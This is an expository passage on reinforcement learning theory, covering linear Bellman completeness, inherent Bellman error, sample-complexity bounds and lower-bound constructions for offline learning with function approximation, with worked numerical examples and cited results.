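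For example, suppose the next state always comes from one of two fixed distributions, A and B, and the state and action determine only the probability p of using A. The features are then (p, 1 − p). If rewards are 0 and V averages 10 under A and 4 under B, the backup is 10p + 4(1 − p), which is 5.5 at p = 0.25. The weights 10 and 4 describe the backup at every state and action, however many states there are.

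The calculation never used the linearity of f, so linear MDPs satisfy a stronger condition than completeness. Any class that contains all linear functions of φ is complete in a linear MDP, so adding functions to the linear class cannot break completeness, as it can in general. Jiang and Xie use this when the right features are unknown but belong to a set of candidates. The union of the linear classes for all the candidates is then complete.

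### Other standard examples

Linear Bellman completeness requires only that the backup of every *linear* function be linear. Tabular problems satisfy it because every function is linear when each of the SA state-action pairs has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere.

The state groupings described earlier, which preserve rewards and transitions between groups, also satisfy completeness, with features that indicate the group and the action. Such a problem need not be a linear MDP for these features. Suppose two states in one group lead to different states x and y, which share another group. A function that takes different values at x and y has a backup that differs within the first group, which no linear function of the group features can represent. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) points out that the problem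 must be a linear MDP if backups of linear functions are linear under every policy and every state has two distinct feature vectors.

The third example comes from control theory. In linear-quadratic control the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and costs are quadratic. Take one dimension, with next state x + u + noise, noise variance v, and cost x² + u² for action u in state x. If the candidate cost from the next step on is p·x² + c, its backup is

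x² + u² + p(x + u)² + pv + c = (1 + p)x² + 2p·xu + (1 + p)u² + (pv + c)

which is linear in the features x², xu, u² and 1. The best action is u = −p·x/(1 + p), and substituting it leaves a multiple of x² plus a constant, so the next backup has the same form. At p = 1 the action is −x/2 and the multiple is 1.5. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, count linear-quadratic control as a case of linear Bellman completeness once the parameters are restricted to a convex set. Some restriction is necessary, because a candidate with a negative coefficient on u² has no lowest cost.

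### Building a complete class from candidate models

A learner without such structure can still construct a complete class if it has a finite set 𝓜 of candidate MDPs that contains the true one. Jiang and Xie describe a procedure that adds to the class the backup of every member under every model in 𝓜, and repeats this step for about as many rounds as the horizon.

With a finite horizon, one can build a separate class for each step, working backward from the constant 0 after the last step. F_H contains the reward function of every model in 𝓜, F_{H−1} contains the backup of every function in F_H under every model, and so on down to the first step. Since 𝓜 includes the true MDP, F_h contains the true backup of every function in F_{h+1}.

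Each round multiplies the number of functions by at most |𝓜|, so the class for the first step has up to |𝓜|^H members and the logarithm of its size is at most H · ln|𝓜|. For a million models and H = 20, this bound is about 276. The logarithm for the separate helper class described earlier is only 2 · ln|𝓜|, or about 28, but fitted iteration with a single class cannot use that helper class. Sample complexity depends on the logarithm, so the amount of data required is moderate, but computation is infeasible because the class may have 10¹²⁰ members and no simple structure for an algorithm to exploit.

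In the discounted setting the construction is only approximately complete. After K rounds from the constant 0, the class contains the result of every sequence of up to K backups, but one more backup may lead outside it. Dropping the earliest of these K + 1 backups gives a function in the class, and the remaining K backups shrink the difference between the two functions to at most γ^K times the largest reward. At γ = 0.95, 90 rounds bring the inherent Bellman error below 1% of the largest reward.

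### Least-squares value iteration

Least-squares value iteration is fitted Q-iteration with a linear class and a finite horizon. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, analyses it for a learner with a full simulator:

1. Choose at most d(d+1)/2 pairs of states and actions, and divide n queries among them so that their features cover every direction well. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that a suitable choice exists.
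2. Set the estimate after the last step to 0.
3. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, query the simulator n times at the chosen pairs. Label each result with r + max Q̂ₕ₊₁(s′, a′), where the maximum is over a′, and fit Q̂ₕ to the labels by least squares.
4. Return the policy that is greedy with respect to the estimates.

Every regression in the third step uses completeness. At the last time step the labels are rewards, so linear rewards are enough. At time step H − 1 the labels average to the backup of the estimate Q̂_H, which contains random errors. Completeness guarantees that some parameter vector fits this target exactly, whatever errors Q̂_H contains. The labels are then a linear function plus noise with mean zero, and ordinary regression theory applies. The learner draws fresh samples at each time step so that the noise is independent of Q̂ₕ₊₁.

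Let ζₕ be the largest difference between Q̂ₕ and the true backup of Q̂ₕ₊₁. Jamieson shows that ζₕ is of order Hd/√n. The factor H appears because the labels range up to about H. One factor of √d comes from estimating d parameters, and the other comes from extending the fit from the queried pairs to all others.

These errors translate into lost reward in two ways. The estimates may undervalue the optimal policy. At any state the learner's highest estimate is at least its estimate for the optimal action, so the shortfall at one step is at most ζₕ plus the average shortfall at the next. Following the optimal policy to the end gives a total of at most ζ₁ + … + ζ_H. The estimates may also overvalue the policy that the learner returns, and following that policy gives the same bound. Together,

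loss ≤ 2 · (ζ₁ + … + ζ_H)

which is of order H²d/√n. A loss of at most ε therefore takes about d²H⁵/ε² queries over all steps, with no dependence on the number of states or actions. The bound is not sharp in every case. For a tabular problem d is SA, and the formula gives S²A²H⁵/ε², well above the optimal rate of SAH³/ε².

With offline data, the learner runs the same regressions on whatever pairs the dataset contains. Jamieson's bound on the loss is then of order √(dH⁴C/n), where C measures how well the data cover the feature directions any policy might visit.

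### How small violations accumulate

Suppose completeness holds only up to an inherent Bellman error ε_B in the worst-case norm. If the learner had unlimited data and always found the linear function nearest to the backup, each ζₕ would be at most ε_B and the loss at most 2Hε_B. For ε_B = 0.01, H = 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.4, compared with a maximum possible return of 20. The learner may undervalue the best policy by 0.2 and overvalue another by 0.2, and so prefer a policy that is 0.4 worse.

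Least squares does not minimize the worst-case error, so small approximation errors at the queried pairs can combine into an error of up to √d · ε_B at other pairs. This happens even in linear bandits. The bound on the loss becomes 2H(1 + √d)ε_B plus the statistical error, or 2.0 in the example if d = 16.

Errors accumulate linearly in H because a backup never enlarges the largest error in the next step's value estimate, so each step adds only its own misfit. In the two-state example the misfit grew in proportion to θ, so with θ unrestricted the inherent Bellman error of that class is infinite and a bound of this kind is vacuous.

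A learner that collects its own episodes can achieve much the same. Zanette and colleagues prove in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) that the total shortfall from optimal reward over K episodes is at most of order

H · d · √K + H · √d · ε_B · K

up to logarithmic factors and with suitably scaled rewards. Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode. Its first part vanishes as K grows, and the second settles at H√d · ε_B, which matches the simulator calculation up to a constant. According to Golowich and Moitra, the linear growth with ε_B cannot be improved in general, even when the data cover the whole state space.

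### Offline data that cover only one good policy

Full coverage is unrealistic for most datasets. Records of competent driving contain few examples of cars leaving the road. A more modest aim is to do at least as well as any policy that the data cover, without requiring coverage of the others. Golowich and Moitra study this problem for linear classes and measure coverage by how well the data span the policy's average feature vector at each step. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its loss relative to a covered policy is at most

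(coverage of that policy) · poly(d, H) · (√ε_B + 1/√n)

With ε_B = 0 this was the first guarantee of its kind under linear Bellman completeness. With ε_B > 0 the square root makes a large difference. Leaving aside the other factors, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to a linear bound and 0.1 here. To bring the contribution down to 0.01, the learner needs features with an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001. (The precise theorem also requires ε_B to be smaller than a constant divided by H²d³ and the square of a bound on the parameters, so 0.01 illustrates the scaling and would usually be too large for the guarantee itself.)

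The square root comes from a trade-off inside the algorithm, which alternates between a critic and an actor. The critic finds the lowest value of the actor's current policy that is consistent with the data. This pessimism protects against actions that look good only because the data on them are scarce. The actor sums the critic's parameter vectors from all rounds so far, adds Gaussian noise, and takes the best action under the resulting vector. At the end, the algorithm returns one of the actor's policies at random.

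The critic needs backups under the actor's policy to be linear, whereas completeness concerns backups with a maximum. If completeness is exact, the first property follows from the second by differentiation. The average of max_{a′} ⟨φ(s′, a′), w⟩ over next states s′ is linear in φ(s, a) for every w. Its derivative with respect to w is the average feature vector of the greedy action, which must therefore also be linear in φ(s, a). This argument fails when completeness holds only up to ε_B, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart. Noise with standard deviation σ smooths the function and keeps the error in the derivative to order ε_B/σ. It also reduces the actor's reward by order σ, since the actor no longer always takes the greedy action. The sum σ + ε_B/σ is smallest at σ = √ε_B, where it equals 2√ε_B.

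One might suspect that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the trade-off. Golowich and Moitra prove that none can, even with two steps, two features and four actions. A simplified version of their construction with two actions shows the difficulty. At the second step the reward is u · φ₁ + φ₂, where u is either 1 or −1. The data contain no variation in φ₁, so the learner cannot find out which. For ε_B = 0.01, the second step takes place in one of two states, and the learner does not know which of them its first action leads to:

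| State | Features of action 0 | Features of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0.995) | (−1, 1.005) |
| x′ | (1, 1.005) | (−1, 0.995) |

A policy that flips a coin has average features (0, 1) and earns 1 whatever u is. The data cover this policy. A learner that maximizes the known part of the reward picks the action with φ₂ = 1.005. It earns 0.005 more than the coin flip in the known part but may lose 1 in the unknown part, leaving a total of 0.005.

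Flipping a coin would solve this small problem, so the full construction adds states in which the two values of φ₂ are 1 + 0.01ℓ and 1 − 0.01ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to 10. At ℓ = 10 they are 1.1 and 0.9, and a coin flip earns 0.1 less than the better action. The learner would have to randomize when ℓ is small and choose the action with the larger φ₂ when ℓ is large. It cannot switch abruptly, because neighbouring states have nearly the same features and the uncertainty about the transitions recurs at every ℓ. In the worst case it loses reward of order 0.1, which is √ε_B.

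An online learner avoids this problem because it can try both actions and observe u. Offline learning is also less sensitive to other kinds of misspecification. For instance, if backups under every policy in a suitable class are nearly linear, the loss of known algorithms grows only linearly with the error. The coin-flipping policy is not optimal in these MDPs, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether linear growth is possible when the covered policy is optimal.

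### The cost in computation

Online learning under linear Bellman completeness needs a number of episodes polynomial in d and H, but the algorithm that Zanette and colleagues analyse must solve a nonconvex optimization problem in every round. Wu and colleagues call this one of the most striking gaps between statistical and computational feasibility, given how simple the setting is.

The obstacle is exploration. In a linear MDP, the learner can add a bonus to its estimate wherever data are scarce, which makes it try unfamiliar actions. The usual bonus depends on a quadratic function of the features, which is harmless in a linear MDP because the backup of any function is linear. Under completeness alone, only linear functions are sure to have linear backups, so the next regression may have no good fit once the bonus is added. Jamieson concludes that completeness is not enough for online learning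 and turns to linear MDPs. That conclusion is fair for bonus-based algorithms, but the bound of Zanette and colleagues shows that it is too strong as a statement about sample complexity.

Wu and colleagues survey the conditions under which efficient algorithms are known:

| Extra condition | Limitation |
|---|---|
| Full simulator | The learner must be able to query any state and action |
| Every feature direction is reachable | In a tabular problem, some policy must reach each state with a sizeable probability |
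| Few actions | Samples and running time grow exponentially with the number of actions |
| Deterministic transitions | Rewards and starting states may be random, but transitions may not |

Golowich and Moitra also proved the result for few actions, in a separate 2024 paper, and it allows random transitions. Wu and colleagues proved the result for deterministic transitions, which holds even with infinitely many actions.

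Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the fitted parameters. If the noise is larger than the estimation error in every direction, which is the obvious choice, the parameters can grow exponentially with the horizon. Even without noise, a backup can lengthen the parameter vector. If S states all lead to one state with reward 1, the value at the second step has a single nonzero parameter, its backup has S parameters equal to 1, and the length rises from 1 to √S. Theorems that assume bounded parameters therefore exclude some simple problems.

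Wu and colleagues add noise only in directions of feature space that the data do not cover at all. With deterministic transitions, the learner can determine the value of any trajectory whose features lie in the span of the earlier data, so no noise is needed there. Any other trajectory adds a new direction to the span for at least one step, which can happen at most dH times in total. Over T episodes the shortfall is at most of order

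d^{5/2} H^{5/2} + d² H^{3/2} √T

up to logarithmic factors. Polynomial does not mean small. For d = 10 and H = 20, if the hidden constants are 1, the average shortfall falls below 1 only after about 80 million episodes. The algorithm also has to solve least-squares problems under convex constraints, which Wu and colleagues do approximately with a random walk. The 2024 preprint of their paper extends the analysis to approximate completeness. The bound gains two terms that are proportional to T and depend on the inherent Bellman error, so a constant average loss remains, as in the bound of Zanette and colleagues.

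Work from 2026 has extended these results but still assumes deterministic transitions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) keeps the completeness assumption, while *Frozen Policy Iteration* replaces it with the assumption that every policy's Q-function is linear. It had been unclear whether efficient learning was possible under that assumption, even with deterministic transitions. For random transitions and many actions, the known efficient algorithms still need a simulator, reachable feature directions or other help, such as an offline dataset alongside online episodes.

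### Whether trained networks come close

The evidence on neural networks is mostly indirect. Jiang and Xie note that training often diverges in deep reinforcement learning, and cite Wang and colleagues (2021), who ran offline algorithms on features from networks already trained on the same task. These features should be about as favourable as learned features get, but errors still grew substantially unless the data came from policies very close to the one being evaluated. This suggests that good features for a task are not automatically close to complete. The error growth is not a measure of the inherent Bellman error, however, because poor coverage can amplify errors even in a complete class.

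A direct measurement is possible in a simulator with deterministic transitions, where the observed label equals the backup. One can take a trained network, compute its backup at many states, train a second network of the same shape on the results and record the remaining error. That error combines the distance from the backup to the class with the failure of training to find the best fit. It also covers only one candidate, whereas the inherent Bellman error is a maximum over the whole class, so a small value could be weak evidence about the other candidates. For fitted iteration, the error along the sequence of networks that training produces is more relevant, because the algorithm never backs up any others.

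## Offline data that do not identify a realizable value function

When a class does not contain the Bellman backups of its own functions, even an infinite dataset may not determine which function is correct. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with two states and one action. State A moves to state B with reward 0, and B returns to itself with an unknown reward r at every step. The only feature is γ at A and 1 at B, so a candidate with parameter θ has value γθ at A and θ at B. The true values are γr/(1−γ) at A and r/(1−γ) at B, so the class is realizable for every r, with θ = r/(1−γ). The data contain only transitions from A to B, which always have reward 0, so they don't determine r.

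At γ = 0.9, A and B both have value 0 if r = 0, and have values 9 and 10 respectively if r = 1. The dataset is identical in both cases, so no algorithm can use it to tell which case holds. The estimate of A's value with the smallest worst-case error is 4.5, which is off by 4.5 in either case.

The methods from the earlier sections all fail here. The label at A is 0 + γθ, which equals the candidate's value at A, so every candidate has zero Bellman error on the data. Fitted evaluation therefore never changes its initial estimate, and the matrix LSTDQ must invert is γ · (γ − γ) = 0.

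These data have good coverage by the usual standard for linear classes, which requires that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data not be close to zero. Here the average is the single number γ² = 0.81, and it could not exceed 1 for features of length at most 1. Such coverage is enough under linear Bellman completeness, because a regression on the covered directions then gives the correct backup everywhere. The class in this example is not Bellman complete. The backup of a candidate with parameter θ is γθ at A and r + γθ at B. Only the candidate itself matches the backup at A, and it matches the backup at B only if θ is already correct.

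Amortila and colleagues also give a version in which the learner must choose between two actions. A second action at A leads to a state C, which pays an unknown reward r′ forever, and a second feature plays the same role for C as the first does for B. The two actions at A can then have any values between 0 and 9, independently of each other. Suppose one of r and r′ is 1 and the other is 0. If the learner picks the first action with probability p, its expected loss is 9(1 − p) when r = 1 and 9p when r′ = 1, so it is at least 4.5 in one of the two cases.

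### Exponential lower bounds for linear classes

The two-state example simplifies a result that Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 for a finite horizon. They assume that the policy's Q-function is linear in d known features and that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data is at least 1/d. This is the largest possible value when feature vectors have length at most 1, because the d eigenvalues then add up to at most 1. Even so, evaluating the policy can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

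With a finite horizon, infinite data would solve the problem. The rewards at the last step determine the last parameter vector, which gives correct labels for the step before, and so on back to the start. The discounted setting has no last step, so this argument has nowhere to begin. The two settings usually give similar results once 1/(1−γ) replaces H, but Amortila and colleagues point out that they differ here.

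Offline learning goes wrong with a finite horizon because small errors grow at every step. In a simplified chain, the data at each step contain d ordinary states, whose features are the d standard basis vectors, and omit one special state, whose features all equal 1/√d. Every ordinary state leads to the special state of the next step with reward 0. If all ordinary states at a step have value v, a linear value function must assign the special state the value d · v/√d = √d · v, and suitable rewards at the special states make this their true value. The ordinary states one step earlier therefore also have value √d · v.

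For d = 4, the value doubles with each step back from the end, so over 21 steps an average reward of 2⁻²¹ at the last step becomes a value of ½ at the first. The learner sees only the rewards of the ordinary states, so to distinguish a value of ½ from 0 it has to detect an average reward of 2⁻²¹, about one two-millionth. If individual rewards are 1 or −1, this takes on the order of 4 trillion samples.

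Zanette proved a somewhat more general lower bound in 2021, again for linearly realizable values. In that construction, offline learning is harder than online learning by a factor exponential in the number of features.

The data in these examples leave out states that matter: B in the two-state problem and the special states in the chain. Concentrability is infinite in both, and in Zanette's construction no data distribution could make it finite. The examples therefore do not rule out that realizability would suffice if the data covered the states themselves, rather than only the feature directions. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and concentrability together are not enough, but they had no proof.

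### Good coverage and a class of two functions

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a counterexample that requires random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, a learner can minimize the Bellman error directly, so realizability and concentrability are sufficient.

An episode starts in a fixed state with two actions. Action 1 leads to a state W. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. The members of this subset are the planted states. From there the process moves to one of three final states, X, Y or Z, where it stays and collects the same reward at every step. A planted state leads to X or Y, and an unplanted state leads to Z or Y. Actions after the first have no effect. W pays 3γ/8 per step, X pays 1 and Y pays 0. The remaining quantities depend on which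 of two families the problem belongs to:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 at γ = 0.9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The learner only has to choose between the two actions at the start, and the right one depends on the family. Within a family, planted and unplanted states have the same value, since 1/4 · 1 = 3/4 · 1/3 and 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 · 1. The value function therefore does not depend on which states are planted, so a class of two functions, f₁ for the first family and f₂ for the second, satisfies realizability for every problem in both families.

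An eighth of the data come from the start state, half from the intermediate states (sampled uniformly, whether planted or not) and the rest from W, X and Y. No transition in the data starts from Z, so the data do not include its reward. Concentrability is still only 16, because no policy can reach an unplanted state and so none can reach Z. In both families, a random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Y with probability 1/2 and to Z with probability 3/8, so looking at each transition separately does not help tell the families apart.

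To tell the families apart, the learner needs to see the same intermediate state more than once. For example, a transition from the start under action 2 identifies a planted state, and a second transition that starts from that state would give information about the chance of reaching X. But 100 random draws from a million states have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat.

The exact theorem is as follows. For every S ≥ 9 and every γ between ½ and 1, there are a family of MDPs with at most S states and two actions, a class of two functions and a data distribution such that

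- in every MDP of the family, the class contains Q^π for every policy π, and concentrability is at most 16;
- any algorithm that uses fewer than c · S^{1/3} samples has an expected loss of at least c′/(1−γ) on some MDP of the family.

Here c and c′ are absolute constants. The proof gives a loss of at least γ²/(32(1−γ)) for up to (S − 5)^{1/3}/20 samples. At γ = 0.9, this loss is about a quarter of the difference in value between the two actions. If the states are black-and-white images of 100 pixels, 540 million samples are not enough to guarantee a smaller loss, even though the function class has only two members.

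The theorem is stronger than the conjecture, which concerned realizability of Q* alone. The same construction works for evaluating a fixed policy, for a horizon of three steps, and for a linear class whose two features are f₁ and f₂. An online learner can solve the problem by trying each action several times and comparing the returns, and the number of episodes it needs does not depend on S.

Completeness fails because both functions in the class are constant across the intermediate states, while the backup of f₁ is not. At γ = 0.9, f₁ has value 2.25 at all of these states. In a problem from the second family, the backup of f₁ is 0.9 · ½ · 10 = 4.5 at planted states and 0.9 · ½ · 10/3 = 1.5 at unplanted ones. The learner could add the missing function if it knew the planted set. Since it does not, a complete class must contain a different function for every possible planted set, and the logarithm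 of the size of the class grows by about 0.56 per intermediate state.

The backup of f₁ averages ¼ · 4.5 + ¾ · 1.5 = 2.25 over the data, which equals the value f₁ already has. Regression fits this average, so fitted evaluation that starts from f₁ stays there even with infinite data, although f₂ is the correct answer.

### Data from a real policy, and whole trajectories

The construction has a feature that one might find artificial. Half of the data start in intermediate states, and many of these are states that no policy could have reached. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, and they prove a second theorem in which the data come from a mixture of distributions that policies do produce. Here the unplanted states of one layer lead to the planted states of another, and only the last layer leads to Z. Action 2 enters layer l with probability proportional to 2⁻ˡ, so with L layers every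 policy reaches Z with probability of order 2⁻ᴸ, and the dataset can almost omit Z without violating concentrability. For any concentrability bound C ≥ 64, an algorithm then suffers a constant loss unless its number of samples is at least of order

min { S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)} }

This bound is weaker, since it allows efficient learning when C and the effective horizon are both small.

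Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this second theorem relies on data from only the first two steps of an episode. They show that policy evaluation can still take 2^{Ω(H)} samples when a single policy generates the data at all steps, even with two actions, a class of two functions and concentrability of order H³.

Jia and colleagues consider what a learner can do with states it sees only once. If all functions in the class agree on two such states, the learner cannot tell whether the states behave alike, and the best it can do is group them and average their transitions. Jia and colleagues define aggregated concentrability as the concentrability of this averaged process and show that it governs the worst-case sample complexity. They also construct a problem in which it is exponentially larger than the ordinary concentrability coefficient.

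In that problem each step has three kinds of state. The policy to be evaluated always moves from the first kind to the second, then to the third, where it stays. The class does not distinguish the first kind from the second, so they form one group. The policy that collected the data usually takes a different action, which keeps the state's kind the same with probability one half and otherwise leads to the third kind. It starts in the first kind H − 1 times as often as in the second, and this ratio changes by at most a factor of 3 in later steps.

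The real policy leaves the group after at most two steps. But nearly all the data in the group come from the first kind, whose next state is also in the group, so in the averaged process the policy stays in the group at each step with probability at least (H−1)/(H+2). For H = 40, it is still there at the last step with probability about 0.026, whereas the data are there with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The ratio is about 28 billion, compared with an ordinary concentrability of order 40³ = 64,000.

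Whole trajectories contain more information than separate transitions, because they show which action led to which state two steps later. In the problem just described, this extra information would reveal the answer. Jia and colleagues remove it by inserting K − 1 extra steps before each original transition. At each extra step, the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One leaves the state unchanged, and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The chance that no replacement occurs is 2^{−(K−1)}, about one in a million for K = 21. After a replacement, the rest of the trajectory no longer depends on what came before, so a trajectory is almost equivalent to a list of independent transitions. The evaluated policy always takes the action that leaves the state unchanged, so its value stays the same. The exponential lower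 bound therefore also holds for trajectories. Jia and colleagues left open whether it extends from evaluating a policy to finding a good one.

### Guarantees without completeness

These lower bounds leave three ways out: better coverage, a second class of functions, or a limit on how badly completeness fails.

In 2021, Xie and Jiang gave an algorithm that relies on better data coverage. It compares the candidate value functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups states and actions at which both candidates have nearly constant values, treats each group as a single state, and estimates Bellman errors in the resulting small problem. It returns the candidate whose largest estimated error across all pairings is smallest. When one candidate in a pair is the true value function, the grouping preserves the true values, so averaging within groups gives the right answer without completeness, as in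 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result on grouped states.

This result requires a condition called pushforward concentrability. For every state and action, including those that no policy visits, the probability of moving to any next state s′ must be at most C times the share of s′ in the data. Foster and colleagues' problem violates this condition because unplanted states lead to Z, which is missing from the data. If the dataset contained even a few transitions from Z, their rewards would reveal the family. The condition can be very demanding. With deterministic transitions, each possible next state must make up at least 1/C of the data, so there can be at most C of them.

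Jia and colleagues analyse a version of this algorithm for policy evaluation. Its sample complexity is of order

C̄ · H⁶ · log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴

where C̄ is the aggregated concentrability, which never exceeds the pushforward coefficient. The fourth power of ε arises because the algorithm sorts states by the values of two functions, each to accuracy ε, and so creates about 1/ε² groups. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with 4 times in most of the earlier bounds. The lower bound grows only as 1/ε, so the true rate is unknown.

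#### Adding a class of density ratios

A learner can also model the occupancy ratio w, which the second section used to weight regressions. Here it serves a different purpose. For a candidate f, consider the average over the data of

w(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π) )

where f(s′, π) averages f over the policy's actions at s′. If w is the correct ratio, this equals the mean Bellman error of f under the policy's own visits, which, as in the proof for the minimax method, is 1 − γ times the error in the predicted value at the start. The expression contains no square, so the double-sampling problem does not arise.

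The learner does not know w, so it takes a class W of candidate ratios and looks for an f whose weighted averages are close to zero for every member of W. The true Q-function passes this test whatever W contains. If W also contains the correct ratio, every f that passes has a small error in its predicted value. In the finite-horizon version that *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* analyses, the threshold for passing is

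B · H · √( 2 · log(|F||W|/δ) / n )

where B is the largest weight in W. The method replaces completeness with a second realizability assumption, and the cost depends on how large W has to be. In the problem of Foster and colleagues, the ratio for a policy that takes action 2 is positive at planted states and zero at unplanted ones. A learner that does not know the planted set therefore needs a candidate ratio for each possible set, and log|W| grows in proportion to the number of states, just like the logarithm of a complete class.

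#### Measuring how incomplete a class is

Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, keeps the minimax estimator described earlier and changes the analysis. Previous error bounds for incomplete classes contain a term of order √C · ε_B/(1−γ), where ε_B is the inherent Bellman error, and this term does not shrink with more data. Zanette's starting point is that the inherent Bellman error is a maximum over the whole class, while the estimator ends up near the true function. At the true function nothing is missing, since its backup is itself. What matters is how quickly the missing part grows as one moves away, and Zanette measures this by

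β = max over f in F of ( min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ ) / ‖f − Tf‖

This is the largest share of a candidate's Bellman error that the class cannot represent. It is 0 for a complete class and never exceeds 1, because g can always be f itself. The minimax estimate of the squared Bellman error is then at least 1 − β² times its true value, so a bad candidate cannot look perfect unless β = 1. For a finite realizable class, the error in the policy's value is at most of order

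1/(1−γ) · 1/(1−β) · √( C · log(|F|/δ) / n )

Incompleteness now slows learning but leaves no permanent error. With β = 0.7, the error bound is 3.3 times as large as for a complete class, and offsetting this would take about 11 times as many samples.

The two-state problem from the second section, with values θ and 2θ, shows how β depends on γ. At γ = 0.95 the squared Bellman error is 0.41θ², of which 0.361θ² lies outside the class. Then β = √(0.361/0.41) ≈ 0.94, which multiplies the error by about 16 and the number of samples by more than 260. At γ = 0.5, β is 0.45 and the error is multiplied by 1.8. At γ = 5/6, where the minimax estimate was zero for every candidate, β is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Fitted evaluation diverges at γ = 0.95 even though β is below 1. Zanette's theorem applies to the minimax solution, and to fitted evaluation only if it converges.

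In the problem of Foster and colleagues, β is exactly 1 because regression on the backups of f₁ returns f₁, so the two results are consistent. The A and B example falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Every candidate has zero Bellman error on the data, so the coverage coefficient C is infinite.

The estimator does not require β, but a practitioner needs to know it to rely on the bound. Computing β requires exact backups, which the learner lacks. With random transitions and a fixed dataset, it is hard to see how to check that β is well below 1. Zanette also notes that there may be no efficient way to find the minimax solution.

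### Completeness when the data cover only an optimal policy

The results so far in this section assume coverage but not completeness. One can also assume completeness with only partial coverage, meaning that the data cover an optimal policy and perhaps little else.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues obtained a positive result in 2021 with a method called Bellman-consistent pessimism. For each policy π, the learner finds all functions in the class that nearly satisfy π's Bellman equation on the data, and takes the lowest value that any of them predicts for π. It then chooses the policy with the highest such value. If the data cover a policy, its lowest predicted value is close to its true value, so the chosen policy is nearly as good as the covered one. The guarantee assumes that the class contains Q^π for every policy considered, along with the corresponding Bellman backups.

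*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that realizability of Q*, Bellman completeness and partial coverage do not suffice for Q-learning methods, which model only Q*. The paper's four-function class, whose completeness we checked in the first section, belongs to the following three-step problem.

At the first step the learner chooses between two actions with average rewards ½ and ½ + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large "high" group, and the other leads to a random state in an equally large "low" group. The learner does not know which states belong to which group. All states in the high group lead to one final state, and all states in the low group lead to another. The final states offer three actions:

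| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the low group | 1 or −2 | −2 or 1 | 0 |
| After the high group | 0 or −2 | −2 or 0 | 1 |

Either the first option applies in both rows or the second does, and the learner does not know which. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, for a total of 3/2 + Δ. The data contain both first actions equally often and always end with z, so they cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2.

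A learner that picks the wrong first action should also finish with z, because a blind choice between x and y earns −½ on average. It then receives ½ in total and loses 1 + Δ. To avoid this it has to find out which first action is better. It can compare rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can wait until some state from the large groups appears twice, once after the first action and once before a final state, which takes about √S samples. The theorem states that to reach an expected loss of ε, the learner needs at least of order

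(1/ε) · min { √S, 1/Δ² }

samples, where Δ can be any number up to ¼. With S = 10¹² and Δ = 0.001, this is of order a million divided by ε. Whole trajectories would show directly where each first action leads, but a longer version of the problem hides this too. The bound for trajectories has 2^H as a third term in the minimum and a polynomial in H in the denominator.

In an ordinary bandit, a learner that fails to distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ. The loss is much larger here because Q* assumes optimal actions after the first. The worse first action's Q* value of 3/2 includes a reward of 1 at the last step, which the learner could collect only by knowing whether x or y is the good action. The learner can therefore estimate Q* at the start to within Δ and still not know which first action is safe, given how it will have to behave later.

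#### Why this does not contradict the positive results

The theorem of Xie, Cheng and colleagues also requires the class to contain the Q-functions of other policies. One of these is the policy that always finishes with z, whose value is 0 at every state of the low group and 1 at every state of the high group. All four functions in the class equal 1 on both groups. A learner that does not know the groups would need a class with a separate function for each way of dividing the states, and the natural logarithm of that class's size is about 0.69 per state. The theorem still holds for this larger class, but its bound grows with the number of states.

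Golowich and Moitra assume only that Q* is realizable, as the lower bound does, but their class is linear. A linear class that contains both candidates for the last step also contains their average. After the low group, this average is −½ at x and y and 0 at z, so its maximum is 0. After the high group, it is −1 at x and y and 1 at z, so its maximum is 1. The backup of the average is therefore 0 on the low group and 1 on the high group. Linear completeness requires the features to represent this backup, so they must separate the two groups. Since the learner knows the features, it can apply what it learns from some states to others it has never seen.

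Both positive results therefore rely on function classes that can express the value of cautious behaviour, whereas completeness of a finite class for Q* concerns only the value of optimal behaviour. In the linear case, the ability to express the value of cautious behaviour follows from completeness, by the differentiation argument in the previous section.

#### What can make Q* sufficient

Because of the lower bound, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* separates the error in estimating Q* from the difficulty of choosing a policy when several candidates for Q* remain. Both are sources of loss, but completeness and density ratios control only the estimation error.

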